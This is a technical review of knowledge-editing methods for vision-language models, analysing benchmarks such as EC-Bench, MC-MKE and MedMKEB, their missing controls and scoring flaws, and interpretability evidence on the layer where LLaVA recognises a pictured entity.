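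This is a real possibility, because text-only models do it. Zhang and colleagues, whose team overlaps with Wu's, ran this control in their overfitting study, with questions like the one about Amazon's founder. On Llama-2-7B, the model from which LLaVA-1.5's language model descends, the correct answer was more probable than the edit's target in 82.9% of cases before editing and in 18.8% after fine-tuning. On GPT-J, MEND lowered the figure from 84.3% to 53.1%. Their fine-tuning set-up differed from EC-Bench's, so the numbers don't apply directly to it, but the effect is large enough to make the missing control a serious gap.

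A blanket answer explains at least part of the confusion after language-side fine-tuning. Only 24.3% of LLaVA's answers about other pictures stay the same after such an edit, so the damage goes far beyond Webb. Wu and colleagues suggest that confusion near 100% may mean the model has overfitted completely and lost its normal ability to handle knowledge about entities, which is a different problem from renaming.

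MEND is a better candidate for renaming, since it preserves 86.8% of the answers about other pictures. This rules out the edited model giving the new answer to every question about who or what an image shows, but it could still give that answer to every question of one kind. In three of the five cases that Wu and colleagues print in full, the question about the other picture asks for a different kind of thing: a university after the edit to an actor, a person after the edit to a band, and a noble house after the edit to a flag. The model could answer "Joseph Cotten" every time it is asked "Who is the actor" without changing its answer about the university.

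There is also evidence that an edit can depend more on the question than on the picture. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) tested edits from VLKEB on BLIP-2 with the image removed or swapped. LiveEdit, a method that alters hidden states, preserved every answer on ordinary unrelated pictures but none on six of these altered inputs. MEND's scores on the same six ranged from 13% to 99.5%, so its performance depends a good deal on which part of the input changes.

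The missing control would be easy to add because Wu and colleagues already have 1,545 confusion questions. They could give each edited model a question written for a different edit of the same kind. If the Webb edit makes the model call Lily Tomlin "Joseph Cotten" about as often as it calls Webb that, the confusion score mostly measures the effect of the question's wording. If the edit affects only Webb's question, their interpretation is right, at least about the link between the two names.

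An edit could also attach the new name to the photograph's background, a possibility the toy model leaves out because it treats the photograph as a single object. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* checked for this with 500 corrective edits on whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird. After the edits, LiveEdit correctly classified 96.2% of new pictures of land birds on land, but only 67.7% of those with water behind them. Masking the background raised its overall score from 83.8% to 92.4%. EC-Bench has no comparable test, so even a good score there would not show that the model was relying on the man's face.

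### Does option A measure the old binding?

Always putting the old entity's answer under A is a poor choice, because models can be biased toward a letter regardless of the answer it labels. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 picked "A" on hard questions nearly three times as often as expected. The bias stayed with the letter when the order of the options was reversed. On easy questions, the model's choices were roughly balanced. Wu and colleagues used the smaller version and asked for easy questions, which should help, but an edit may make a model less certain.

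Some arithmetic shows how much this could matter. Suppose unedited LLaVA knows the answer to a share k of the questions and otherwise picks "A" with probability a. Its persistence score is then

k + (1 − k)a

A complete rebinding would change the answer to every question in the first group to "B", provided the model knows the matching fact about the new entity. The score would then be (1 − k)a. The table starts from LLaVA's actual score of 92.2%.

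| Chance of guessing "A" | Share of answers known | Score after a complete rebinding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| 75% | 68.8% | 23.4% |
| 90% | 22.0% | 70.2% |

Even a model that guesses "A" nine times in ten should fall to about 70% after a rebinding. MEND scores 92.1%, so letter bias could hide a rebinding only if it were almost total. It isn't total on mPLUG-Owl2, where IKE lowers the score from 84.7% to 26.7%. Letter bias therefore doesn't undermine the conclusion that MEND leaves the old binding largely in place on LLaVA.

 

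Scores in the middle of the range are harder to interpret. Vision-side fine-tuning lowers LLaVA's score to 51.2%, which could mean that about half the bindings changed, or that the altered projector made the model answer at random. A lower score also doesn't show that the model chose "B", because the score counts only "A" answers. Language-side fine-tuning lowers persistence to 72.3% and new binding generalization to 33.7%. Some of those edited models may have answered "Joseph" where the question called for a letter, though this is an inference.

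Some EC-Bench questions are also flawed. For the edit from County Tipperary to County Waterford, the model must say whether the place is in (A) Munster or (B) Leinster. Both counties are in Munster, so a perfectly edited model should answer "A", but EC-Bench would count that as a surviving old binding. For the edit from the Bee Gees to The Clash, the options are Australia and England, and the Bee Gees could reasonably be linked to either. The instructions to DeepSeek-Chat include an example with a wrong answer, which names Kirsten Johnson as the director of *Please Give*, a film by Nicole Holofcener.

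Another example question in those instructions can be answered without a picture. It asks which principality the subject is a district of and gives Monaco and Morocco as the options, but Morocco is a kingdom, so only Monaco fits. The instructions tell DeepSeek-Chat to choose a property that makes the old entity's answer highly predictable, which makes questions like this more likely.

A model can also get the old answer from the picture without recognising anyone. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) describes a subject whose French national team uniform was enough for the model to infer that he spoke French. The uniform would still be in the picture after a faithful edit. The same study counts an entity as identified only if the model can name it from the image. A stricter persistence test would keep only edits where the model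 could do this before the edit. It would also list the old answer as option A half the time and ask every question once with no image.

### Shared answers in the new-binding test

Wu and colleagues require the two entities to have different answers for persistence, but not for new binding generalization. Shared answers are likely in the latter because Huang and colleagues paired entities with many relations in common. Their portability questions draw on relations such as nationality, occupation, language, genre and time zone. Webb and Cotten were both American actors, so a question about the nationality of the man in the photograph would have the same answer before and after the edit. A model that still identified him as Webb would get it right.

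Questions with the same answer for both entities probably account for some of the 40.4% that unedited LLaVA scores, along with partial credit and easily guessed answers. They also limit how much an edit can raise the score, because it cannot improve an answer that was already correct. The remedy is to score only the questions on which the two entities differ, and to report how often the model gives each entity's answer. One set of open-ended questions would then measure both bindings, without multiple-choice letters.

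### Confusion in SERAC and IKE

Neither SERAC nor IKE changes the original model's weights, so their confusion scores cannot come from altered knowledge of Webb. SERAC's text-only classifier probably matches "Who is the actor Jack Webb?" to the similarly worded question in its memory, and the counterfactual model then answers with the stored name. This inference fits SERAC's low image locality, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the same cause.

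With IKE, the question about Webb follows a prompt that answers a similar question with "Joseph Cotten" and gives examples of applying new facts to reworded questions. The prompt does not mention that the photograph used to be of Webb, and this test includes no photograph, so answering "Joseph Cotten", though wrong, is an understandable reading of the instructions.

IKE's other results look more like rebinding, with lower persistence and higher scores on facts about the new entity. None of the four changes in the toy model predicts that combination along with high confusion. IKE probably shows this pattern because its prompt contains the new name, which also likely explains its portability scores. Removing the prompt or emptying SERAC's memory eliminates the confusion. The failure isn't evidence for a shortcut inside the model, but it matters in practice because a user who asks about Webb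 while the edit is active still gets a wrong answer.

### Why text locality fell

Text locality is far lower for several methods in EC-Bench than in VLKEB, while image locality is mostly similar. This discrepancy is relevant to the missing control. Each cell gives the VLKEB score first and the EC-Bench score second, in per cent.

| Method and model | Text locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|
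| Language-side fine-tuning, LLaVA-1.5 | 86.3 → 59.3 | 29.2 → 24.3 |
| MEND, LLaVA-1.5 | 99.4 → 81.4 | 90.1 → 86.8 |
| MEND, mPLUG-Owl2 | 99.6 → 86.9 | 90.5 → 90.7 |
| SERAC, mPLUG-Owl2 | 100.0 → 40.1 | 1.3 → 3.0 |
| IKE, mPLUG-Owl2 | 64.9 → 44.6 | 16.6 → 16.5 |
| KE, mPLUG-Owl2 | 55.8 → 82.2 | 21.1 → 51.5 |

Wu and colleagues say they kept the settings of Huang and colleagues, but the published settings differ in places. For example, MEND trains for up to 50,000 iterations on LLaVA in EC-Bench and 40,000 in VLKEB. Differences in training could explain some of the change for MEND and SERAC, but not for IKE, which has no training, or for language-side fine-tuning on LLaVA, which uses the same layer, learning rate and number of steps in both benchmarks.

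A new scoring rule doesn't explain SERAC's score of 40.1% either. When SERAC passes a question to the original model, the answer is the same as before the edit, so any measure of consistency would score it 100%. The lower score means that SERAC is now intercepting many of the text-only questions.

The simplest explanation is that the questions changed. VLKEB used random general-knowledge questions unlike the edits. Questions closer to the edits in wording or subject would lower the scores of SERAC, IKE, MEND and fine-tuning alike. KE's score rises instead, but its edits on mPLUG-Owl2 also succeed less often than in VLKEB (79.4%, against 89.1%) and disturb answers about other pictures less, so it probably makes weaker changes. This explanation is an inference, because the cases that Wu and colleagues print include a question for image locality but none for text locality.

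If the new questions ask who or what a named entity is, MEND's 81.4% on LLaVA would be some evidence for renaming over a blanket answer, because a blanket answer would have changed the responses to nearly all of them. The 59.3% for language-side fine-tuning would then suggest a mixture of renaming and wider damage. If the questions are about something else, it remains unclear for both methods whether renaming or a blanket answer is the better explanation.

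## Tests of whether edits carry across text, images and applications

Other studies supply part of the control that EC-Bench lacks by testing edited models on questions worded like the edit but about something else. None includes a text-only question that names the old entity, so none directly measures entity identity confusion. Their results still help show whether an edit renames one entity or attaches the new answer to a type of question. The studies also test whether edits spread when they should, from a picture to a fact or from text to a picture.

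### Recognition edits and fact edits

In MC-MKE, a recognition edit changes an image-entity binding and a fact edit changes an entity relation. Fact edits are text questions paired with an all-black image, because the models' input format expects an image. Zhang and colleagues then test consistency, which is whether answers that depend on the edited binding or relation reflect the edit. After a recognition edit, this test is much the same as portability. After a fact edit, the model should also give the new fact when given the entity's picture.

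The test items are better controlled than VLKEB's. Zhang and colleagues kept a case only if their models could already name the entity in the picture and answer the factual question with and without the picture. The models also had to know the matching fact about the new entity, so missing knowledge cannot explain a low consistency score. Answers had to match the target or a listed alias exactly, which removes the partial credit for shared words.

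The table gives results in per cent for 920 recognition edits to InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, in that order. Both date from 2023 and use a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Reliability | Locality | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, vision side | 89.6 / 98.0 | 0.3 / 66.4 | 38.1 / 16.7 |
| Fine-tuning, last language layer | 98.5 / 95.8 | 0.0 / 0.6 | 9.1 / 8.7 |
| MEND, vision side | 32.4 / 7.6 | 93.2 / 56.7 | 18.4 / 11.4 |
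| MEND, language side | 88.6 / 26.5 | 53.2 / 67.3 | 9.5 / 4.5 |
| SERAC | 98.5 / 95.8 | 87.7 / 83.9 | 9.1 / 8.7 |
| IKE | 68.3 / 47.6 | Not tested | 49.1 / 60.6 |

SERAC matches language-side fine-tuning on two scores because its counterfactual model here is the original model fine-tuned on the edit.

A consistency score of 9% may mean that no edits carried over. On MiniGPT-v2, vision-side MEND edits succeeded only 7.6% of the time, yet 11.4% of the consistency answers were right. Some of those answers must have been right without a successful edit, perhaps because they are correct for both the old and new entities.

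These results match the weak transfer of facts in EC-Bench. Zhang and colleagues don't report what the wrong answers were, so it is unclear whether the model still answers with facts about the old entity.

The locality scores, which measure whether the model can name what other pictures show, are more informative. Both models could do this before the edit, but hardly ever after fine-tuning of the last language layer. As in EC-Bench, damage this broad suggests that the models learned to give the same answer for every picture rather than a new name for the edited subject. InstructBLIP edited with language-side MEND falls in between, still naming about half of the other pictures correctly.

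Fact edits look much more consistent, with language-side fine-tuning scoring 90.4% on InstructBLIP and 91.2% on MiniGPT-v2. But for these edits the correct answer is the same with or without the picture, so a model that gave it to every question would also pass. Locality was 4.0% and 2.0%, respectively. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and regard the recognition edits as the necessary check.

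### From a text edit to a picture

In *Can Knowledge be Transferred from Unimodal to Multimodal?* (2025), Fang, Wang and colleagues studied whether a text edit also changes a model's answers about images, a property they call transitivity. In their example, a text edit changes the author of *The French Lieutenant's Woman* from John Fowles to William Gibson. They then show the model an image of the book and ask, "Who is the author of the book in the image?" They ran the benchmark's 1,324 test cases on BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, all from 2023, and described the results as largely consistent across the three models.

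They also added a stability score, which uses questions that keep the relation but change the entity. For example, after the Fowles edit, the model should still name the real author of *To Kill a Mockingbird* when shown the book. The table gives LLaVA's results as percentages. Both stability columns use questions with pictures, but for the last column the edits were also made with pictures.

| Method | Edited fact, text question | Edited fact, picture question | Stability after text edit | Stability after picture edit |
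|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 99.3 | 30.7 | 6.5 |
| IKE | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.2 | 22.1 |
| MEND | 98.6 | 67.9 | 46.1 | 14.4 |
| SERAC | 90.0 | 26.1 | 14.4 | 0.7 |
| ROME | 97.8 | 30.6 | 57.9 | Not reported |

ROME's edits seldom carry over to the picture question. LLaVA may retrieve the author through different parts of the network when it sees the book than when it reads the title. A simpler explanation is that it doesn't recognise the book. Fang and colleagues do not describe a recognition filter like MC-MKE's, and unedited models often cannot use what they know when a picture replaces a name. Nikandrou and colleagues tested a newer model, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5, on factual questions about cultural concepts. It correctly answered 30.0% of the questions that named the concept and 16.4% of those that showed it in a picture.

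Fang and colleagues looked for evidence of the first explanation inside the model. They scored each MLP neuron by scaling it up from zero to its normal value and adding up how strongly the probability of the right answer responded. Then they compared the most important neurons for the text question with those for the picture question. When at least 15% of the picture question's top neurons were also important for the text question, ROME's edit carried over to the picture question 75.7% of the time. When at most 5% were, it carried over 1.5% of the time. Failed recognition could also produce this difference, since a model that has not recognised the book would not be expected to use the neurons that store its author.

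Fine-tuned edits carry over to the picture nearly every time, but their stability is poor. Fang and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning links the wording of the question directly to the new answer, without using the picture. The stability scores support this better than the neuron evidence, which is weak. In fine-tuned models, 2% to 3% of the neurons involved in recognising the book also took part in answering the author question, compared with 3% to 6% after ROME.

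After MEND's picture edits, LLaVA scored only 14.4% on stability, which is tested with questions worded like the edit but about a different entity. The same edits preserved 85.9% of its answers to unrelated picture questions, so MEND again looked precise on the standard score. Fang and colleagues give no stability score for the unedited model, but it was probably much higher than 14.4%, since a ROME-edited model reached 57.9%. These edits changed facts such as authorship, not identities, so they do not prove that MEND's identity edits behave the same way. However, they make a blanket answer a serious explanation for some of the confusion in EC-Bench.

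ROME's edits do not carry over to images. This differs from entity identity confusion because a wanted change fails to spread. Fang and colleagues chose not to test whether image edits carry over to text questions because they think such edits are impractical, given that data with images are scarcer than text.

### Answers that ignore the picture

*Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing*, published at AAAI 2026, uses the term "transient blindness" for an edited model's tendency to answer from a familiar question and ignore the picture. In its example, an edit makes a model say that a boy's shoes are black. The edited model still answers "Black" when it is shown yellow shoes and asked a similar question.

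The study's test framework, De-VQA, recombines questions and pictures from the edited pair, a pair with a similar question but a different answer, an unrelated pair, and an unrelated question with no picture. It scores seven of the combinations. The table gives these scores, in per cent, for MEND edits from VLKEB. The last column gives the scores with the study's remedy added.

| Question | Picture | MiniGPT-4 | BLIP-2 | BLIP-2 with remedy |
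|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited | Unrelated | 5.4 | 12.9 | 50.2 |
| Unrelated | Edited | 77.1 | 66.1 | 67.0 |
| Edited | None | 100.0 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Similar | None | 27.7 | 40.9 | 50.9 |
| Edited | From the similar pair | 27.1 | 42.1 | 51.6 |
| Similar | Edited | 18.4 | 18.1 | 49.4 |
| Similar | Its own | 27.5 | 43.1 | 51.9 |

The scoring is lenient because any answer other than the edited one passes, even a wrong one. It can also be too strict. If the similar question is just a rewording, the edited answer is correct for the edited picture, but the sixth row counts it as a failure. A higher score in that row is therefore not clearly an improvement.

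The last row comes closest to the missing control. For the Webb edit, the similar pair might be another actor's photograph with the question "Who is the actor featured in this image?" The low scores mean that after a MEND edit, the model often gives the new name for similar pairs too. MiniGPT-4 is also one of the EC-Bench models, so some of its errors probably come from the wording of the question.

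A blanket answer does not explain all the results. Without a picture, the edited question almost never produced the new name on VLKEB, but on questions from MMEdit it produced the edited answer more than 90% of the time. On VLKEB, then, MEND seems to attach the new name to the question plus the presence of some picture. But EC-Bench found that naming Jack Webb in a text-only question also produces the new name. Neither renaming nor a blanket answer predicts both results, and nobody has run both tests on the same edited model.

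MEND-edited models seem to fail to use images only when a question resembles the edit. LLaVA's old binding persistence in EC-Bench shows that these models still use images in some cases.

The study explains the effect by tracing which input tokens most influence the answer. The trace starts from the vector at the final position in the last layer and works backwards, following attention to the tokens that contributed most. In the edited layers, image tokens contribute much less relative to text tokens after a MEND edit than before. To check the method, the study masked all tokens the trace marked as unimportant in the top four layers, and the models kept at least 87% of their performance.

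A model that has recognised the picture could still show only a small contribution from image tokens in the last few layers, because attention may already have copied information about the person from those tokens to the text tokens. The tests with swapped pictures are more direct evidence that the edited answer does not depend on the picture's content.

The remedy adds locality terms to MEND's loss for three kinds of input: the edited question with an unrelated picture, the edited question with no picture, and a similar question with its own picture. Locality reportedly improved by 17% on average, which matches a mean gain of about 17 percentage points across two models and two datasets. The gains on VLKEB were smaller, about 11 points for BLIP-2 and 7 for MiniGPT-4. On BLIP-2, reliability fell from 98.8% to 95.7%.

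This is still an output-level objective, but with better-chosen samples. It improved results on most of the combinations it was not trained on, which supports the view that the problem comes partly from what current losses leave out. The resulting model still failed nearly half the tests with similar questions.

The study also tested the remedy on a Qwen model, whose score on inputs related to the edit rose from 9.9% to 51.5%. The model is labeled Qwen2.5-VL, but the cited paper and listed layers belong to the original Qwen-VL from 2023, so it is unclear whether the result covers a newer model.

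### From a text edit to a generated image

Some newer models can generate images as well as answer questions. In *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) made text edits to three of these and examined the images the models then produced. Their benchmark, UniKE (unrelated to the 2024 editing method of the same name), has 2,971 edits, such as changing the colour of an apple from red to blue. The image prompt never mentions the new colour, so a blue apple has to come from the edit. They used a separate vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, to judge whether each image showed the change.

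The headline result compares text success of about 92% with image success of at most 18.5%, but these figures come from different runs. When the AlphaEdit method was used to edit relations, such as a person's occupation, in the model OmniGen2, about 92% of the text answers and 13.2% of the images were right. The best overall image score, 18.5%, came from editing BLIP3o-4B with PMET, a method that rewrites selected weights in the middle layers. Text success in that run was 76.3%. The gap is large in both runs, although text success may be overstated because the test checks only the first token of the answer.

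Gao and colleagues also had the edited model write out the relevant fact before drawing. The model writes this statement itself, so it can only use what the edit has changed. The table gives overall results for PMET, in per cent.

| Model | Right answer in text | Right image, drawn directly | States the edited fact | Right image after this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis-U1 | 72.2 | 9.7 | 53.6 | 28.3 |
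| BLIP3o-4B | 76.3 | 18.5 | 53.2 | 19.3 |
| OmniGen2 | 76.2 | 11.4 | 52.0 | 16.0 |

The gain of 18.6 points on Ovis-U1 was the largest for any combination of model and method. On BLIP3o-4B the step barely helped, though the model produced the edited fact about half the time.

Gao and colleagues suggest that the edit changes the language model's internal vectors enough to alter a word but not to steer the image generator. In Ovis-U1, a fixed projection between the two seems to filter out much of the change. Writing the fact first made the shift in the generator's input 8.6 times larger in Ovis-U1 and 2.1 times larger in BLIP3o-4B, which fits the difference in their gains.

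Part of the gap comes from how the prompts are worded. Success on text prompts fell by roughly 70% when they placed the object in a realistic scene instead of asking about it directly. The edit was tied closely to its original wording, and image prompts are worded differently. Some facts are also hard to show in an image. Uniforms and tools can indicate an occupation, but a picture of a book seldom shows who wrote it.

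These edits concern facts and attributes, not recognition, so this failure differs from entity identity confusion. Like the failure of ROME's edits to carry over to images, it shows that an edit can change one way a model arrives at an answer and leave others unchanged.

### Medical images

Medicine is the most closely tested application. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) built *MedMKEB*, a benchmark of 6,987 questions about medical images. Each edit replaces the correct answer with the most similar wrong option. They tested three general models from 2023 and three medical ones.

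The same pattern appeared on the medical model HuatuoGPT-Vision, where MEND scored 100.0% on reliability and 87.0% on image locality but only 23.2% on portability. IKE had the best portability score on that model, at 42.4%. These low portability scores resemble the failure of facts to transfer in EC-Bench, though the model may not have known the further facts.

IKE, by contrast, usually failed to make the edit at all on LLaVA-Med, a medical model related to LLaVA. Its reliability was 7.9% on LLaVA-Med and 100.0% on LLaVA. Xu and colleagues suggest that medical training had weakened the model's ability to learn from text in the prompt.

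A later study casts doubt on the high reliability scores. In *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models*, Zhu, Wu and Shen (2026) made corrective edits and let the models write their answers freely, without teacher forcing. MEND's reliability for single edits was 26% on LLaVA-Med and 18% on the 7-billion-parameter HuatuoGPT-Vision, where Xu and colleagues had reported 97.6% and 100.0%. Scoring is probably a major cause of the gap, since Zhu and colleagues wrote their own test code to avoid the teacher forcing in existing editing libraries. But the two studies also used different questions and trained MEND differently, so the gap cannot be attributed to scoring alone.

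The M3Bench benchmark has 16,276 questions and covers six models, including Qwen3.5-2B, a general model from 2026. The table gives its results for single edits, in per cent. LoRA trains small additions to the weights. GRACE and BalancEdit store each edit separately and apply it only when a new input produces activations close enough to the stored ones.

| Test | MEND | GRACE | BalancEdit | LoRA |
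|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edited answer is correct | 56 | 77 | 99 | 99 |
| Same question, unrelated image: right answers kept | 62 | 79 | 58 | 25 |
| Same question, image with the same finding: wrong answers fixed | 55 | 91 | 75 | 94 |
| Image with several findings: wrong answers fixed | 27 | 33 | 42 | 88 |
| Image with several findings: other right answers kept | 16 | 27 | 41 | 34 |
| Later scan of the same patient: no new error | 30 | 21 | 37 | 32 |

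The second row reports another version of the missing control, run on a current model. After one LoRA edit, Qwen3.5-2B was asked the same question about unrelated images and kept only a quarter of its correct answers. This matches transient blindness and the blanket answer, and it shows that the problem is not limited to models from 2023. It does not show entity identity confusion, which would require the damage to be tied to one particular old entity.

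Damage also builds up over many edits. On LLaVA-Med, LoRA kept 65% of the correct answers to other questions about the same image after one edit, and 3% after 200.

Zhu and colleagues attribute these side effects to the models representing different medical concepts with similar internal vectors. In their sample of 4,000 image-text pairs, the average cosine similarity between these vectors was about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. When they edited HuatuoGPT-Vision on brain and lung images, LoRA also changed the model's representations of heart and abdomen images, while BalancEdit mostly left them unchanged. The similarity makes interference plausible, but the study did not test whether making the representations less similar improves edits.

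BalancEdit's caution can keep an edit from working where it should. In one case, an edit taught a model to identify a single brain lesion, but it failed on an image of the same patient with a second lesion. The stored edit is either on or off, and a scan with several findings may fall outside its range.

An edit can also carry over to images where it no longer applies, such as follow-up scans. One edit correctly taught a model that a patient's chest scan showed consolidation, a filling of the lung's air spaces. Three months later the patient's lungs were healthy, but the edited model reported consolidation again. Edits to a person's identity should carry over to other pictures of that person, but carrying over a diagnosis is dangerous because the patient's condition can change.

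## Measurements of where an image becomes a recognised entity

The argument that late edits take a shortcut depends on the layer at which the model recognises the man in the photograph, which researchers can measure. If LLaVA-1.5 has identified him as Webb before layer 29, an edit to layers 29 to 31 can change only what happens after recognition. Published estimates for LLaVA range from the first few layers to about layer 20, largely because the studies measured different things. In some newer models, recognition may happen before the language model starts.

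### Two stages of recall

Good evidence from text-only models supports the idea that a model first identifies an entity and then retrieves facts about it. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to work out that the performer is John Lennon, whom the prompt never names, before it can answer "Yoko Ono". They copied the internal vector at the word "Imagine" into a second prompt that makes the model describe what the vector represents.

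One of the models tested was Llama-2-7B, the text-only model from which LLaVA-1.5 derives. On questions it answered correctly, the unnamed entity appeared in 56% of cases, first at layer 9 on average. The final answer appeared at the end of the prompt in 73% of cases, at about layer 16.

The order matters because a model runs each layer only once per token. If it identifies Lennon too late, the layers that could have supplied his wife's name may already have run. Biran and colleagues tested this with back-patching, which copies a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and lets the model continue. It could fix up to 66% of the questions the model had got wrong. That figure is an upper limit, because a question counted as fixed if any pair of layers worked.

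A model can also store a fact but be unable to retrieve it at the layer where it is needed. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small eight-layer models from scratch on invented facts. The models learned every fact, but they could use a fact as the second step of a question only if it had been used that way in training. The intermediate entity was represented correctly by layer 5, but the layers above had never learned to look up facts that had not served as second steps from an entity's internal vector. Training those upper layers further on the missing facts, supplied as internal vectors, substantially improved the results.

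Answering a question about the role played by the man in a photograph takes the same two steps, identifying the man as Webb and recalling that Webb played Joe Friday. The first step is much easier when the question names Webb.

### How tracing, patching and probing work

Causal tracing compares three runs of a model on the same prompt. Hase and colleagues' 2023 study of localization illustrates it with the prompt "the Space Needle is in the city of", which the model completes with "Seattle".

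1. In the clean run, the model reads the sentence normally and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. The researcher saves all the internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. In the patched run, the noise stays, but the researcher restores the saved vector at one position and layer, and lets the model finish.

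The effect of that position and layer is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

effect = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.462, the effect would be 0.5. Repeating the third run for every position and layer maps where the information travels. Researchers often restore several neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer may have too little effect to detect.

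Tracing can find only the information that the corruption removed. Noise on a name or an image shows where the model carries information about that name or image, so the choice of which to corrupt matters for LLaVA.

The third run is an example of activation patching, which copies internal vectors from one run into another. The two runs can differ in something other than noise, such as which person appears in the photograph. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that estimates the effect of every layer without a separate run for each. It multiplies the difference between the clean and corrupted vectors by a gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each vector.

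Researchers use linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to find where a model represents what a picture shows. They collect vectors from one layer for many labelled pictures, train a probe on some of the vectors, and test it on the rest. High accuracy means that the information is present in a form that is easy to read, but not that the model uses it.

### Swapping one person's picture for another's

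The most direct evidence about named people comes from *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*. Nearly two-thirds of the entities in its dataset are celebrities, and the rest are landmarks, paintings and logos. In the experiment, LLaVA has to identify the subject of one picture. Partway through the run, the vectors at all the image positions are replaced with those from a run on a different picture, to test which name LLaVA outputs.

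Swapping in another picture's image vectors at an early or middle layer usually makes LLaVA-1.5-7B give the name that belongs to the inserted picture. From about layer 20 onwards, the model still gives the original name, because by then the identity has moved from the image positions to the text positions. The switch came at layer 17 in one variant of a related model, LLaVA-MORE, and at layer 24 in another.

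These numbers are upper limits on when recognition happens, since a model could identify the person earlier and move the result later. All three come before layer 29, which is good evidence that the default edits to LLaVA-1.5 in EC-Bench act after the model has recognised the person.

The same study compared questions that show an entity with questions that name it, using only entities the model could identify. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 27.6% of questions correctly when the entity was shown and 45.3% when it was named. The gap was much smaller for Qwen2-VL, which answered 43.3% and 47.6% correctly.

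One common error was to answer a question about the spouse or parent of the person in the picture with the pictured person's own name. An edited model that answers "Joseph Cotten" to every question about the photograph may therefore have had this weakness before the edit. Low new-binding scores in EC-Bench may also reflect this weakness, because even after a perfect rebinding, LLaVA would still be poor at using what it knows about a person who is shown but not named.

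### Evidence for the first few layers

Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*. They traced LLaVA-7B on factual questions about pictures and found that the MLPs in layers 1 to 4 had the largest effect on the answer. In the text-only model with the same language backbone, the important MLPs were in layers 4 to 7. Restoring a single layer was enough to see an effect in LLaVA, but five had to be restored at once in the text-only model. A second vision-language model, based on Phi-2, showed a similar early pattern.

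They corrupted the question but not the picture. For a picture of the Space Needle, the clean question was "Which city is this building located in?" The corrupted question replaced "this building" with "Taj Mahal", so the model no longer needed the picture. They then restored activations from the clean run and measured how far the answer "Seattle" recovered.

This is a poor test of where the model recognises the Space Needle, because the picture is intact in both runs and the corruption removes only the question's reference to the building. Restoring the early activations at the replaced words may do little more than restore that reference, after which later layers can identify the building as usual. In the text-only model, the replaced words are the entity's name, so the same procedure removes the entity itself. The results for layers 1 to 4 and layers 4 to 7 are therefore not fully comparable.

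Basu and colleagues also measured how much information moves through attention from each visual token to the words "this building". The largest contributions came in the first attention layer, from roughly the last 36 of the 576 visual tokens. Basu and colleagues suggest that these tokens summarise the image.

If the tokens run row by row from the top of the picture, the last 36 cover only the bottom row and a half of the grid, which would seldom include a person's face. It is therefore plausible that they summarise the picture, because attention in the vision encoder can put information about the whole picture into any patch. But they are also the visual tokens closest to the question, and attention may favour them for that reason. The measurement shows how much the tokens contribute, not what they contain, so it is weak evidence that the building's name is present by layer 1.

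Basu and colleagues also tried the more obvious corruption, adding noise to the visual tokens and the words "this building" at the same time. Even when they restored ten layers at a time, none stood out. They concluded that noise on so many tokens is too hard to undo.

### Evidence for the middle and late layers

Venhoff and colleagues first compared how models answer factual questions about an entity when given its picture and when given its name. They showed each vision-language model a picture from Wikipedia, kept it only if the model identified the entity, and asked a factual question about that entity. They asked the same question, using the entity's name, of the text-only model on which the vision-language model was built. Models trained on images and text from the start have no separate text-only version, so the researchers asked those same models the question with the name.

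Eleven of the 14 models did worse with pictures. The table gives accuracy in per cent on 1,000 questions for eight of them. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the model reasoned in writing before it answered.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with reasoning | Picture, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30 | 19 | 35 | 18 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44 | 28 | 45 | 37 |
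| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41 | 23 | 46 | 28 |
| Pixtral-12B | 41 | 36 | 45 | 48 |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | 68 | 56 | 72 | 71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 43 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40 | 40 | 41 | 46 |
| GPT-4o | 77 | 73 | 79 | 79 |

The models differ more than the count of 11 suggests. LLaVA-style models lose over a third of their accuracy, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B drops by 2 points, which could easily be chance. Gemma 3 loses nothing in either size tested, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B does slightly better with pictures. The newest models in the set date from 2025.

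Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, found a much larger gap across seven models from the InstructBLIP, LLaVA and GPT-4V families. Average accuracy was 84.7% when the question named the entity and 42.1% when the entity was shown only in a picture. They kept only questions that the model had already answered correctly when given both the name and the picture. This excludes facts the model doesn't know, but it also raises the score for named questions, which probably explains much of why the gap is larger. In LLaVA, correct answers to picture questions tended to gain probability in layers 15 to 25 and wrong answers in later layers, which is consistent with some recognitions coming too late to be useful.

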